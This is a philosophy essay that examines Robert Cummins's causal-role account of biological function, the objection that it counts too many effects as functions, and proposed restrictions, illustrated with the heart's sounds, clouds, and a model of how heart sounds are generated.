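# The Liberality Objection to Cummins's Account of Function, and the Restrictions Proposed to Meet It

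## Cummins's account of what a function is

Biologists often explain a part of an organism by giving its function. They say, for example, that the kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood and that chlorophyll has the function of enabling plants to photosynthesise. Engineers and psychologists talk the same way about circuits and minds. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s over what such statements mean and what, if anything, they explain. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity of the larger system containing it, relative to an explanation of that capacity. Philosophers now call this a causal-role function. Critics raise the liberality objection, which is that the account counts far too many effects as functions, and much of the later literature consists of proposals to narrow it.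 The dispute began with organisms, but it also applies to artificial neural networks, because researchers who analyse such networks also assign functions to their parts.

### What a part is for and what it merely does

The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound. The same beating muscle regularly produces both effects, yet almost everyone would say that pumping is what the heart is for and that the sound is just something it does. Usefulness doesn't explain the difference. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson mentions a doctor who hears something wrong in a patient's heartbeat and saves the patient's life. The sound greatly benefited that patient, but few people would call it a function of the heart.

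Someone who states a part's function may be explaining either why the part is there or how the whole does what it does. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, illustrates this with myelin, the sheath around some cells in the brain. A neuroscientist who says that myelin has the function of making signals travel efficiently over long distances might be explaining why brains contain myelin or how brains perform certain complicated tasks.

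Larry Wright answered the first question in a 1973 article. He proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Windscreen wipers are on a car because they clear water, and they clear the water because they are on the car. Noses hold up glasses but are not there because they do so, which makes holding up glasses a lucky benefit rather than a function. For living things, the natural way to explain the "because" is by natural selection, and several later philosophers built it into the definition. They defined a trait's selected-effect function as the effect for which past selection favoured it. Hearts exist now partly because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood left descendants, but not because of the sound those hearts made.

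Cummins tried to answer the second question, which he thought was the only one of the two that natural scientists answer when they cite a function.

### The two assumptions Cummins rejected

Cummins found the same two assumptions behind nearly every earlier account of function. The first is that scientists ascribe a function to a part in order to explain why the part is present. The second is that a part performs its function by having effects that serve some activity or condition of the containing system. Philosophers who held the second assumption had to say which activity or condition counted, and they chose one in advance, such as proper working order, health, or the survival of the species.

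The first assumption had already caused trouble for Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel. Both took an explanation to be an inference from general laws and particular facts, so anyone who explained the heart by its function should be able to deduce that an animal has a heart from the fact that its blood circulates. The deduction is valid only if a heart is necessary for circulation. It isn't, because surgeons have used artificial pumps to keep blood circulating in vertebrates. A defender of Nagel could limit the claim to normal circumstances, in which no surgeon has intervened, but Cummins replied with the example of the kidneys. The function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, but someone with a sound right kidney would get rid of the waste without it, and having two kidneys is normal. It doesn't help to say that only the pair has a function, because then, if anatomists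 had at first known only of the left kidney, everything they said about its function would have been false.

These cases count against a theory of explanation at least as much as against the assumption. As Godfrey-Smith observes, Wright did not use that theory, so he did not need to deduce the presence of hearts from circulation. But Cummins also argued that what a natural part does is causally irrelevant to its presence. One can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Artefacts are a special case. A sundial has a gnomon, the piece that casts the shadow, because someone believed it would show the time and put it there for that reason. Without that deliberate act, the gnomon's function would not explain its presence. Cummins imagines a stone fragment that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people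 have used as a sundial ever since. The fragment's function is to tell the time, but that does not explain why it is there.

Cummins rejects the obvious reply that natural selection takes the place of the maker. His example is the contractile vacuole, a structure that expels excess water from single-celled organisms living in fresh water. Marine species have it too, although they face the opposite problem with water, and the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. An organism has the vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan that specifies it. Mutation alters such plans, and selection can only eliminate the bad ones.

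Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, answers that nothing has a single cause. If selection favoured a trait for what it does, the trait must have determined whether at least some ancestors survived or bred, and without those ancestors neither the present animal nor its trait would exist. This seems right, although Cummins's later paper *Neo-teleology* still argues that anyone who explains a trait's presence by its function trivialises natural selection. The disagreement matters little here because, as Millikan grants, the error, if it is one, does no harm to Cummins's definition, which concerns how the organism works and not why its traits are there. She and Godfrey-Smith both keep the two notions of function and insist only that nobody confuse them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes the same pluralism as one of the current positions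 in the field.

Cummins argued against the second assumption by examining the candidate theories in turn. (He called every theory of this type a "selected-effects" theory, a label that in his paper has nothing to do with natural selection.) Hempel had proposed that a function is an effect that helps to keep the system in proper working order. But being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions, so the proposal explains the functions of the parts by an unexplained function of the whole. If "working order" instead means being alive and healthy, the proposal gives the wrong result for the sex organs of certain salmon, because the fish die of using them. It also gives the wrong result for adrenalin, which speeds up the metabolism and thereby helps overweight people lose harmful fat, though nobody counts that among the functions of secreting it.

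Contribution to the survival of the species works better, and Cummins conceded that it fits a great many uses of the word "function" in biology. It gives the right result for the salmon, and also for freshwater protozoans successfully moved into the sea. Their vacuoles stop expelling excess water, and a biologist would probably say that the vacuoles had lost their function. But it gives the wrong result for pigeons that have no serious predators, plenty of food nearby and no need to migrate. For such pigeons, flying would merely waste energy, so it would no longer help the species and might even harm it. Biologists would still say that a function of the wings is to enable pigeons to fly, and they would still explain flight by the anatomy of wing and skeleton, unless the birds stopped flying, like penguins or ostriches.

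The pigeon example counts against any account that ties functions to present survival value. A selected-effect account can accommodate it, because past selection favoured the wings for flying, whatever flying does for pigeons now. Cummins also took the example to show that people continue to speak of functions here because there is still a complicated capacity to explain and a particular way of explaining it. A list of approved effects, even one that matched biologists' usage exactly, would not explain why anyone calls those effects functions.

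### The analytical strategy

A capacity, here, is anything a system or part is able or disposed to do under given conditions, whether or not it is useful. Sugar has the capacity to dissolve, meaning that it would dissolve if placed in water. The containing system is the larger whole whose capacity someone wants to explain. Cummins distinguishes two ways of explaining a capacity.

Sometimes a general law is enough to explain what an object does. Cummins calls this kind of explanation the subsumption strategy, since it brings the case under a law. For example, certain objects rise by themselves when released under water. To explain this, we need only the fact that they are less dense than water, Archimedes' principle, which gives the upward force on anything submerged, and the ordinary law connecting forces with motion. Those laws hold of all objects, including the ones that sink.

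The analytical strategy explains a capacity by breaking it down into other capacities, usually simpler ones that belong to the parts, and showing how exercising them in an organised pattern amounts to exercising the original. Cummins's example is an assembly line. Each point on the line has a task that the workers or machines there can perform, and when they all perform their tasks in the right order, the line produces the finished product. Cummins calls any organisation that could be written as a flow chart a "program".

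A worker on an assembly line can do many things, and she probably does quite a few of them during a shift. Her function on the line is the one that helps explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, a skill that is irrelevant to the first may be her function with respect to the second. Both descriptions can be true because each belongs to the explanation of a different capacity.

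Circuit diagrams work the same way. Each symbol stands for any physical object with a certain capacity, and the connecting lines show how those objects are organised. Physiologists divide an animal into circulatory, digestive and nervous systems, then explain what each system can do by what its organs can do, and so on until the remaining capacities are simple enough for general laws to cover. Cummins thought the strategy had its widest use in psychology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of colour vision. Three kinds of cone cell in the retina respond differently to different wavelengths of light, connections among cells combine the responses, and the signal goes on to the visual cortex. Researchers have explained the cones' capacities by how molecules in their pigments change when light strikes them.

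### The definition

With the strategy in place, the definition follows quickly. A function is a capacity that someone cites in an explanation of this type. In Cummins's symbols, lightly rearranged:

On Cummins's account, x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analytical account A of s's capacity to ψ, if and only if (i) x can φ in s, and (ii) A appropriately and adequately accounts for s's capacity to ψ, partly by appeal to x's ability to φ in s.

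The Greek letter φ (phi) is a placeholder for a description of what the part does, and ψ (psi) for a description of what the whole does. Here is the definition applied to the heart.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the case of the heart |
|---|---|---|
| x | the part | the heart |
| φ | what the part does | pump |
| s | the containing system | the circulatory system |
| ψ | what the containing system does | transport food, oxygen and wastes |
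| A | the analytical account of how it does so | the explanation on which a pump drives blood through connected vessels |

So the heart functions as a pump in the circulatory system, relative to this explanation of transport, because the heart can pump and the explanation depends in part on its doing so. In ordinary speech people say only that the heart functions as a pump. Cummins thinks they can omit the rest because transport is the capacity almost everyone has in mind when talking about hearts.

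Neither condition concerns how x came to be where it is or whether φ-ing is good for anyone. Millikan illustrates this with the rain cycle, in which clouds have the function of producing rain although rain is not their purpose. A heart too damaged to pump does not satisfy condition (i), so it seems to have no function to fail at, yet a doctor would say that it was malfunctioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Cummins explicitly refused to treat this as a defect. Godfrey-Smith thinks that the account does have room for malfunction. On his view, a heart malfunctions relative to an explanation if it can't do something that other hearts do and that matters to the explanation.

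Anyone who applies the definition must choose a containing system, a capacity of that system, and an analysis of that capacity. A bee contains parts with functions, but the bee itself has a function only when someone explains what the hive can do. The choice of capacity matters because a system can have several. Millikan's example is a washing machine, which cleans clothes, rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room, and a part that contributes to one of these may be irrelevant to the others. Functions also depend on the analysis. Stirring has different functions in different recipes, and even at different points in the same recipe, so a cook who says what stirring is for has a particular recipe in mind.

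Each of these choices involves smaller ones. An engineer who analyses the washing machine's capacity to clean clothes must decide which operating conditions and inputs to allow for. Millikan points out that the clothes might also come clean if the machine filled and then stopped, while the floor underneath it shook in just the right way. Hot water from a bucket is not part of the intended operation of a modern machine, though it was in the 1920s. One cannot determine any of this by examining the machine itself. Millikan adds that it would be cheating to settle it by appeal to what the designer intended, because Cummins's functions are supposed to make no reference to design.

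Once someone has chosen the system, the capacity and the analysis, it is a question of fact whether the heart can pump and whether its pumping helps to move oxygen around the body. The only words in the definition that might limit those choices are "appropriately and adequately". An account is presumably inadequate if the parts lack the capacities it attributes to them, or if exercising those capacities in the stated pattern would not yield ψ. But an explanation of how the circulatory system makes its noise could be true in every detail and would certainly mention the heart, so whether making noise is a function of the heart depends on whether that explanation is appropriate. The definition contains no test for appropriateness. Cummins discussed it separately, and held that it comes in degrees, according to how much an analysis explains.

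## The liberality objection, premise by premise

Cummins had used this problem against Hempel and Nagel a few pages before giving his own definition. According to Cummins, Hempel saw that "function" can't simply mean "effect", since the heartbeat produces heart sounds, though producing them is not its function. Hempel's remedy was the test of proper working order. Nagel's general formula, however, defined a part's function as enabling a system to engage in some process, without restricting which process.

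Cummins pointed out that this rules out little, because any effect of a part contributes to some activity or condition of the containing system. The beating heart keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet, and the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. If contributing to some process or condition were enough, these would be functions. Cummins also applied the test to a simple proposal of his own, that to state the heart's function is to say that vertebrates with a beating heart exhibit circulation. Vertebrates with a beating heart also exhibit heart sounds, so the proposal fails for the reason Hempel gave.

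Counting only contributions to a respectable goal, such as life and health, does not always exclude unwanted functions. In a 1966 article that Cummins mentions in a footnote, Frankfurt and Poole observed that heart sounds contribute to health and survival because doctors use them in diagnosis. A theorist who wants to exclude the sounds must therefore also restrict how an effect may contribute to health.

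Cummins then dropped goals from the definition, which left him open to his own objection. Amundson and Lauder (1994) explain in *Function Without Purpose* that a theorist who knows a system's goal in advance can rule out any effect that doesn't serve it. Cummins could no longer exclude effects this way. Amundson and Lauder defend him and call the usual counterexamples whimsical, but they agree that he needed some other constraint.

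### The argument and its weak points

Written out in steps, the objection is this:

1. The account allows an inquirer to analyse any capacity of any system.
2. For almost any effect of a part, some capacity of a containing system depends on that effect.
3. So, on this account, almost any effect of a part is one of its functions.
4. But a part's functions differ from its mere effects.
5. So the account is false, or at least incomplete.

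Premise 1 is true of Cummins's original definition, at least if one ignores the word "appropriately", because he put no condition on the capacity of the whole. A defender can add one, for instance that the capacity must help the organism survive, or that the system must have a certain kind of organisation. Several later philosophers have done so, but amending the account does not show that the original avoids the objection. Cummins instead relied on "appropriately" to restrict the account, and he accepted that it would draw no distinctions at all if appropriate analyses were too easy to find.

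Cummins could hardly deny premise 2, since it was his own. An example from the biologist George Williams, quoted in Garson's *The Functional Sense of Mechanism* (2013), helps show why it holds. Williams asked whether we should regard the paws of a fox as a mechanism for constructing paths through snow, and answered that clearly we should not. But a fox does have the capacity to leave a path through snow, and it has that capacity because of what its paws do. One can usually treat any other effect of a part the same way, by attributing it to the whole animal and calling it a capacity.

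The trick produces a capacity that depends on the effect, but Cummins's definition also requires an analysis of that capacity, and "The fox can leave a path because its paws can" barely analyses it. So premises 1 and 2 do not by themselves yield step 3. The critic also has to assume that whenever a capacity of the whole depends on some effect of a part, there is an appropriate analysis of the capacity that mentions the effect. Cummins didn't need this assumption when he was arguing against Nagel, whose formula required only that the system need the part in order to carry out the process. The objection is therefore somewhat weaker against Cummins than against Nagel. It still has force, because a critic can look for capacities that do have a detailed and organised analysis but are the wrong sort of thing to give parts functions.

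Step 3 also leaves out a qualification. The definition implies only that almost any effect is a function relative to some analysis. A defender might accept this as harmless, since nearly every object is to the left of something and nobody concludes that the word "left" applies too widely. The critic will reply that "function" doesn't behave like "left". An anatomist who says that the heart's function is to pump seems to be claiming something about pumping that she would deny about heart sounds, whatever she was trying to explain.

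That reply relies on premise 4. Everyone in the dispute agrees that functions differ from mere effects, but they disagree about how. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan says that Cummins can contrast functions with accidental effects only if "accidental" means not helping to explain the capacity under analysis. The heart's noise is then a mere effect for someone explaining transport, but not for someone explaining noise. The critic wants a difference that doesn't depend on which capacity is being explained.

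According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins answered that there is no objective difference and that everything depends on researchers' interests. This goes further than what he wrote. In a footnote, he considers the possibility that his definition merely describes arbitrary usage, and says he is unable to take it seriously. He thought there was a real difference between talking of the heart as a pump and as a noise-maker, although one of degree.

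Whether the account is false or only incomplete depends on what it is an account of. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, distinguishes saying that the function of the heart is to pump blood from saying that a rock functions as a paperweight. She thinks only the first has to do with purpose, and she suggests reading Cummins as having defined "functions as", in some of its uses. On that reading, examples of things that function as something without having a purpose don't count against his definition. But Cummins's definition explicitly covers both expressions, so a defender who adopts Millikan's reading has to give up Cummins's claim to have defined both.

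Philosophers also disagree about what counts as evidence for premise 4. Millikan dismisses attempts to state necessary and sufficient conditions for using a word. She intends her own definition of function to be theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water, and says that ingenious fictional counterexamples don't test such a definition. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a similar theory but argues, against Millikan, that conceptual analysis has an important role in the philosophy of science. According to Amundson and Lauder, Neander meant the concepts of biologists, not those of ordinary speakers. The best-known counterexamples to Cummins involve hearts and clouds, which are not fictional, so Millikan's position doesn't rule them out. But it does make it less clear how much it matters that a statement about hearts or clouds sounds odd.

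### Four kinds of counterexample

The critics' examples have less in common than their shared label suggests, and a reply to one may not answer another.

Some examples involve a part that undoubtedly has a function, such as the heart, and the complaint is that Cummins's account gives it too many. Heart sounds are the standard case. Amundson and Lauder report another from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who noted that the heart has mass and therefore contributes to the organism's weight. Someone who requires the parts of a system to work together in an organised way can dismiss the weight example quickly, because a body's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts, however they are arranged, and a stopped heart weighs as much as a beating one. They will have to say more about the sound, because it depends on the heart's activity, and its tempo depends on how fast the heart beats.

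In other examples the whole system seems to be of the wrong kind. Millikan describes clouds as making the rain that fills streams and rivers. The capacity to be explained might be how the soil stays moist enough for plants to grow. Amundson and Lauder attribute a similar example to Neander, about the movements of geological plates in a tectonic system. Ranking the effects of each part and keeping the most important would not help here, because making rain is probably the most important thing that clouds do in the water cycle. A defender must either accept that clouds have functions or find something wrong with the system as a whole, as Amundson and Lauder do and as Davies later does on different grounds.

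Millikan accepts it and denies only that clouds have a purpose. Amundson and Lauder list her example with Neander's and Sober's as a counterintuitive result for Cummins's account, but her objection is milder than this grouping suggests.

A case that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Paul Griffiths is harder to classify. A bit of dirt gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The system is ordinary, since pipes are for carrying liquid and plumbers fit valves to them on purpose. Attributing a function to the dirt seems wrong because it is there by accident. But Cummins can't exclude it for that reason, because he allowed that a hollow left in a rock by a glacier may have the function of holding holy water. People use the rock, whereas nobody need know about the dirt, but his definition doesn't require use.

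Harmful capacities are another problem for Cummins's account. His remark about the appendix was already an example, and McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, gives a more elaborate one. He says the heart's function is to pump blood, not to limit lifespan by clogging the coronary arteries until a heart attack kills the organism. McClamrock considers a heart attack a breakdown, so the account needs a limit on which activities and conditions of the containing system count.

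Garson's example is myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts acetylcholine receptors in the muscles. These receptors make muscles contract in response to a chemical signal from the nerves, so disrupting them can cause paralysis. Any explanation of the paralysis will mention the receptors, so it seems that Cummins must say that causing paralysis is one of their functions. Garson thinks that the receptors' function is to make muscles contract and that paralysis results when something prevents them from doing so.

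Cummins's definition requires a capacity that the receptor has, but the receptor contributes to the paralysis mostly by failing to respond. One could say that it has the capacity to be disabled by the immune system. This strains the word "capacity", and Cummins noticed the same strain in saying that sugar has a capacity, and not just a disposition, to dissolve. But he treated the change from "disposition" to "capacity" as one of terminology, and his definition doesn't exclude capacities to undergo things. Being disabled would then be the receptor's function, which is no less strange than its function being to cause paralysis.

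Harmful capacities are the hardest of these cases to exclude by requiring complexity. Garson allows that functional analysis may require a system to have the right kind of internal complexity, and that what the whole does may have to differ enough in kind from what the parts do. Such conditions might explain why a dropped vase does not have the function of falling to the ground. They don't explain why the neural tube, the embryonic structure that develops into the brain and spinal cord, does not have the function of producing anencephaly, a fatal condition in which much of the brain is missing. I think this is right, because the development of a disease can involve as many parts, interacting in as complicated a way, as the development of a healthy organ.

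However, a harmful effect can sometimes be a function. Some tumours alter the proteins they produce during immune therapy and so become more resistant to it. Garson says that this resistance has a function for the tumour but not for the patient, and suggests that some relations between parasites and their hosts may work in the same way. A rule against harmful capacities therefore has to specify which system the capacity must not harm.

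The remaining complaint is that functions should not depend on what anyone chooses to study. As Garson describes them, the causal-role theory and its more recent variants define a part's function as its contribution to some phenomenon that interests a research community. A community interested in the pathology of myasthenia gravis, he says, would be entitled to call muscle paralysis a function of the receptor.

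This complaint does not need an absurd example. Suppose physiologists had only ever wanted to explain how blood carries oxygen and food around the body, and had no interest in explaining noise or paralysis. The account would have produced no absurd functions in practice. A critic could still object that the account makes pumping the heart's function only because of what physiologists decided to explain, when hearts had this function long before there were any physiologists.

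Garson's version is a little too strong as a description of Cummins's own definition, which refers to an analysis but not to a community. If an appropriate analysis of paralysis cites the receptor, then the receptor has a function relative to that analysis, whether or not any laboratory is interested. What researchers want to know would affect only which functions they talk about. This again depends on what "appropriate" means. If an analysis becomes appropriate when somebody wants it, Garson is right about Cummins. His version better describes the theory of Carl Craver, whom he is also discussing and who does hold that what a whole system is for depends on the people investigating it. Garson himself grants that once a community has decided what the whole system's function is, there are substantive constraints on which functions it can give to the parts.

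Millikan shows that inquirers have to decide which changes in an organism belong to its operation and which are damage, as well as choosing a capacity and the conditions and inputs to allow for. One analyst may call a change damage while another treats it as irrelevant to the system because he has set different limits on normal inputs and surroundings. Living things, as she puts it, don't come with instructions on these matters. She concludes that biologists who want to use Cummins's notion need principled ways of marking out the systems they analyse, but she doesn't take this to refute him.

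### False statements and odd ones

Someone who calls the account too liberal may mean that it implies false statements. For example, the critic may hold that making noise is not a function of the heart, though Cummins's definition implies that it is. Or the critic may make the weaker claim that the statement about noise is perhaps true in some sense, but Cummins can't explain why it sounds absurd when the statement about pumping doesn't.

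Cummins has a good answer to the charge of falsehood. Unless someone says otherwise, people take the topic to be transport. Noise plays no part in explaining transport, so the unqualified statement is false on his account, as the critic wants. It is true only when somebody makes clear that the topic is the noise of the circulatory system, and then it isn't obvious that it should be false.

The same idea explains some of the oddness. Cummins says that "The heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong because the usual background is transport, and that it sounds worse because nobody uses the heart's noise in an analysis of this kind. He adds in a footnote that the statement wouldn't even sound odd if a psychologist were explaining some psychological disposition by the heart's regular thumping.

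This works well for heart sounds but less well for the other examples. Anyone who talks about what clouds do for the soil probably has the water cycle in mind, and explanations of the water cycle mention that clouds produce rain. So the background is familiar and the analysis is in use. If only those things mattered, "The function of clouds is to make rain" should sound as natural as the statement about the heart and pumping, but to many people it doesn't. Millikan can explain this, because on her view listeners may hear "function" in the sense that implies a purpose. The receptors raise the same difficulty. Doctors explain the paralysis of myasthenia gravis by what happens to acetylcholine receptors, but it would be very strange for a doctor to say that paralysis was the receptors' function.

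The modest charge is therefore the harder one to answer, and it is the one Cummins took up. Discussing the noise of the circulatory system, he allowed that, relative to some analytical explanation, the heart's function might well be to produce a throbbing sound. He worried that an obviously trivial explanation of the noise would be enough to support this claim, not that his definition would force anyone to say something false. To prevent that, he had to say what makes an analysis trivial.

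## Cummins's own answer: some analyses explain more than others

To find out what makes an analysis trivial, Cummins made up a trivial one. Each part of a mammal's circulatory system continuously makes its own sound. Together these sounds form a "circulatory noise" that all mammals have and that the system can produce at different volumes and tempos. The heartbeat makes the noise throb, faster or slower depending on the heart rate.

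All of this is presumably true, and it has the form the definition requires, since it explains something the whole system can do partly by something the heart can do. If that form were enough, producing a throb of variable tempo would be a function of the heart. Cummins couldn't reply that the noise is useless to the animal, because he had just rejected every account that starts from a list of approved effects. He had to find fault with the explanation itself, and he thought it explained hardly anything.

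### Three measures of explanatory interest

Cummins held that the explanatory interest of an analysis is roughly proportional to three things:

1. how much less sophisticated the analysing capacities are than the capacity they explain;
2. how different in type they are from that capacity;
3. how complex an organisation the analysis attributes to the parts or processes.

His remark about recipes clarifies the first measure. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, if no step takes special skill. The recipe explains how a novice manages it because stirring and pouring are so much easier than baking a cake. Only the capacity has to be simple, not the thing that has it. A worker on an assembly line is far more complicated than a toaster, but tightening one of the toaster's screws is a simple task.

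A computer is the best example of the second measure. Its components store ones and zeros, while the machine as a whole solves logic problems, which seems to be a different kind of activity. Cummins thought this was why automata theory, the mathematical study of abstract computing machines, appealed to psychologists. It offered ways to break very sophisticated tasks down into very simple ones, and so showed how a brain made of fairly simple components could, in principle, recognise patterns.

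Cummins expected the third measure to increase with the other two, because when the parts do something very different from what the whole does, it takes elaborate organisation to produce the one from the other. This is often true, but not always. In a team of church bell-ringers, each person sounds one bell and the team plays a long sequence of changing patterns. The organisation is elaborate, although the ringers and the team do the same type of thing. Conversely, a gas pushes steadily on the walls of its container because its molecules keep hitting them. A steady push is rather unlike a collision, but the molecules are not organised at all.

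Cummins doesn't say how to weigh the measures when they conflict. He also doesn't define "less sophisticated" or "different in type". Craver (2001) complains about this in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, and adds that the measures are only symptoms of an interesting explanation. Still, the two explanations Cummins wanted to compare differ enough that rough judgements will do.

| Measure | Explaining the transport of food, oxygen and wastes | Explaining the circulatory noise |
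|---|---|---|
| Gap in sophistication | Large: supplying every tissue in the body is much harder than squeezing, carrying fluid or letting it through one way | Very small: throbbing at different tempos is hardly more sophisticated than beating at different rates |
| Difference in type | Fairly large: the heart pushes on a fluid, while the system delivers oxygen and removes wastes | Very small: the parts make sounds and so does the whole |
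| Complexity of organisation | Large: blood has to pass through the heart, the lungs, the heart again and the rest of the body, in that order | Very small: the sounds simply combine |

The entries for difference in type are the least secure, because they depend on how one describes the capacities. If transport means moving blood, then the heart and the system do much the same type of thing. And if the heart contributes to the noise by beating, which is a movement, that differs slightly in type from a sound. Cummins said only that, for the noise, the two sets of capacities differ little, if at all, in type and sophistication.

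Cummins also cared about organisation because the more an explanation depends on how the parts are organised, the less it depends on what they are made of. A person and a machine may solve a problem in substantially the same way, although one is flesh and the other metal. A bell and a synthesizer can make similar sounds, but nobody would expect the same explanation to fit both, because the bell's sound depends on its metal and its shape. A sophisticated hypothesis about organised capacities would have nothing to explain in the bell. Cummins put the circulatory noise at the same end of the scale, where he said one could explain the capacity by general laws without losing much, and talk of functions becomes strained and pointless.

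Cummins admitted that there is no sharp line on this scale. As organisation matters less, the analytical strategy becomes less appropriate and talk of functions makes less sense. He conceded that philosophers might find this disappointing, but thought there was "no help for it".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the measures to a bit of dirt that acts as a one-way valve in a pipe. The dirt can obstruct the flow of liquid, and the pipe can control it. The first capacity is neither less complex than the second nor really different from it, so the explanation has no interest. This seems right, but a brass valve fitted in the same place by a plumber would score exactly the same. The measures therefore can't support the critic's view that the valve has a function and the dirt doesn't, because they apply to the explanation and not to how the part got there. In a footnote, Cummins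 sets aside the intentions of designers and users, though he agrees that people often identify a thing's function with what it was designed or is normally used to do. He could say that the brass valve has its function on other grounds, but then the measures wouldn't be what distinguishes it from the dirt.

The dirt's low score can also rise when the analysis covers a larger system. Suppose the pipe belongs to the heating system of a large building, and an engineer explains how the system keeps forty rooms at the right temperature. Her explanation includes boilers, pumps, thermostats and the one-way flow of water through that pipe, which she attributes to the dirt. The explanation scores well on all three measures. Because Cummins's measures apply to a whole analysis, a part that contributes something very simple can score well when the rest of the system is complex.

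### Two readings of "appropriately and adequately"

The definition requires an analysis to account for the capacity "appropriately and adequately", and these are different requirements. The psychologist John Watson tried to explain maze running as a chain of conditioned responses, in which the stimulus for each response was either the previous response or something met along the way. This analysis scores very well on the three measures because it breaks a complicated ability into very simple ones. But Cummins reports that it proved of limited value. A high score evidently doesn't make an analysis adequate, since an analysis can have the right form without being a good account of how anyone runs a maze. The measures must therefore concern whether it is appropriate, and Cummins leaves unclear what happens to a function when the score is low.

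Cummins may have meant appropriateness as a condition on having a function at all, since the word is part of his definition. On this reading, the simple account of the circulatory noise is not appropriate, so the heart has no noise-making function relative to it. This would answer the liberality objection, because the critic has to assume that an appropriate analysis is always available.

The problem with this answer is that it needs a threshold. According to Cummins's definition, a part either has a function relative to an analysis or doesn't, whereas explanatory interest comes in degrees. Cummins names no cut-off, and his remarks about the scale suggest that he didn't believe in one. Wherever the cut-off was, two analyses that differed only slightly in organisation could fall on opposite sides of it, and a part would then have a function relative to one but not the other.

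A defender could instead say that functions themselves come in degrees, so that the heart is very much a pump and only slightly a noise-maker. This view is coherent, but it is not quite Cummins's definition, and it gives poor results for parts that do something simple. An eyelid keeps dust out of the eye by covering it. Covering the eye and keeping dust out of it show almost no difference in type or sophistication, and very little organisation is involved, yet keeping out dust is as clear a function as any in the body. The defender can raise the eyelid's score by bringing in a larger capacity, such as the animal's ability to see well over a lifetime, but the same move rescued the claim that the dirt in the pipe has a function.

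The other possibility is that Cummins was offering a guide to when functions are worth talking about. Any true and adequate analysis would then give functions to the parts it cites, and we would use the measures only to decide which of those functions deserve mention. His wording often supports this reading. He calls talk of functions at the low end of the scale strained and pointless rather than false, and he ends the paper by saying that the appropriateness of function statements is a matter of degree, without mentioning their truth. On this reading he needs no threshold, because advice about what is worth saying can come in degrees.

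But on this reading the measures exclude nothing. Cummins would have to accept the critic's conclusion that almost any effect of a part is a function relative to some analysis, and add that most of these functions are uninteresting. The word "appropriately" would also not belong in the definition, because it would not affect whether a part has a function.

Weber (2026), in *Causal Role Theories*, describes the account in a way that fits this permissive reading. He says that if an investigation aimed to understand how the circulation produces sound, the heart's function would be to make thumping noises. His example concerns what investigators want to know, which is different from explanatory interest in Cummins's sense. An analysis can do well on all three measures when nobody has asked for it, and a doctor may urgently want one that does badly. If investigators' aims are enough to determine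 the heart's function, as Weber's example suggests, then making noise remains its function in that investigation even if the analysis does badly on the measures.

Neither reading fits everything Cummins wrote. He concedes that the claim about throbbing may be true relative to some analysis, which sounds permissive, but he refuses to let the simple account support it, as if an analysis had to meet some condition. Perhaps the most natural way to reconcile these remarks is to say that a better analysis of the noise would support the claim.

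### How the heart makes its sounds

A doctor with a stethoscope hears two sounds in each heartbeat. The first comes when the two valves between the upper and lower chambers close, and the second when the two valves leading out to the arteries close. Each sound therefore has two parts, one from the left side of the heart and one from the right. *The CirCor DigiScope Dataset* notes that, at rest, the two parts of the first sound come so close together that they are hard to tell apart.

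Shahmohammadi, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Hemodynamics-driven mathematical model of first and second heart sound generation*, simulated how this happens, starting from a theory Rushmer proposed in 1955. When the pressure difference across an open valve reverses, blood begins to flow backwards and pushes the valve shut. The backward flow then stops abruptly, which makes the blood, the valve and the surrounding walls of the heart and arteries vibrate.

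In the model, the blood on either side of a valve is a pair of masses, and the valve and the surrounding walls act as springs and dampers that connect and hold them. The equation of motion is

M**a** + C**v** + K**x** = **f**

Here **x** gives the displacements of the two masses, **v** their velocities and **a** their accelerations. M stands for the masses, C for the damping and K for the stiffness of the tissues, and **f** is the force from the pressure difference across the valve. The equation is Newton's second law applied to two masses joined by springs. The researchers solved it for each of the four valves, taking the pressures and blood volumes from a simulation of the whole circulation.

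The simulation's results were close to measurements, though closer in some cases than in others. The first sound followed the closing of the mitral valve, on the left side of the heart, by 27 milliseconds in the simulation and 22 in experiments on pigs. The second sound followed the closing of the aortic valve by 15 milliseconds in the simulation and 27 in the experiments. In simulated exercise, the first sound grew louder, as it had in an earlier clinical study of healthy young people, and the second hardly changed, which also matched experimental findings. In a simulated heart with a weak left ventricle, pressure in the ventricle rose more slowly, so the mitral part of the first sound was quieter. The ventricle also took longer to contract, which delayed the closing of the aortic valve, sometimes so much that the two parts of the second sound came in reverse order.

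This explanation does much better on Cummins's measures than the one he made up. Valves close, blood flows and stops, and walls stretch and spring back. Unlike the capacities of the parts in Cummins's example, none of these is a capacity to make a sound, and each is simpler than producing a double beat whose loudness and spacing change with exercise and disease. The organisation also matters, because the four valves have to close in a certain order, and the vibrations from the two sides can reinforce or partly cancel each other depending on their timing.

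A defender of Cummins might answer that the heart makes its sounds as a bell does. The equation is a general law about masses and springs, and the result depends on how stiff the tissues are, just as a bell's note depends on its metal. This is a fair description of what happens at a single valve once the force on it is known. But when each valve will close and how great the pressure across it will be can't be worked out from Newton's law alone. The researchers got that information from the organisation of the circulatory system, and without it nobody could explain why a weak ventricle reverses the order of the sounds. Besides, Cummins expected every analysis to end in capacities that general laws can explain, and the heart's pumping is also eventually explained by the physics and chemistry of muscle.

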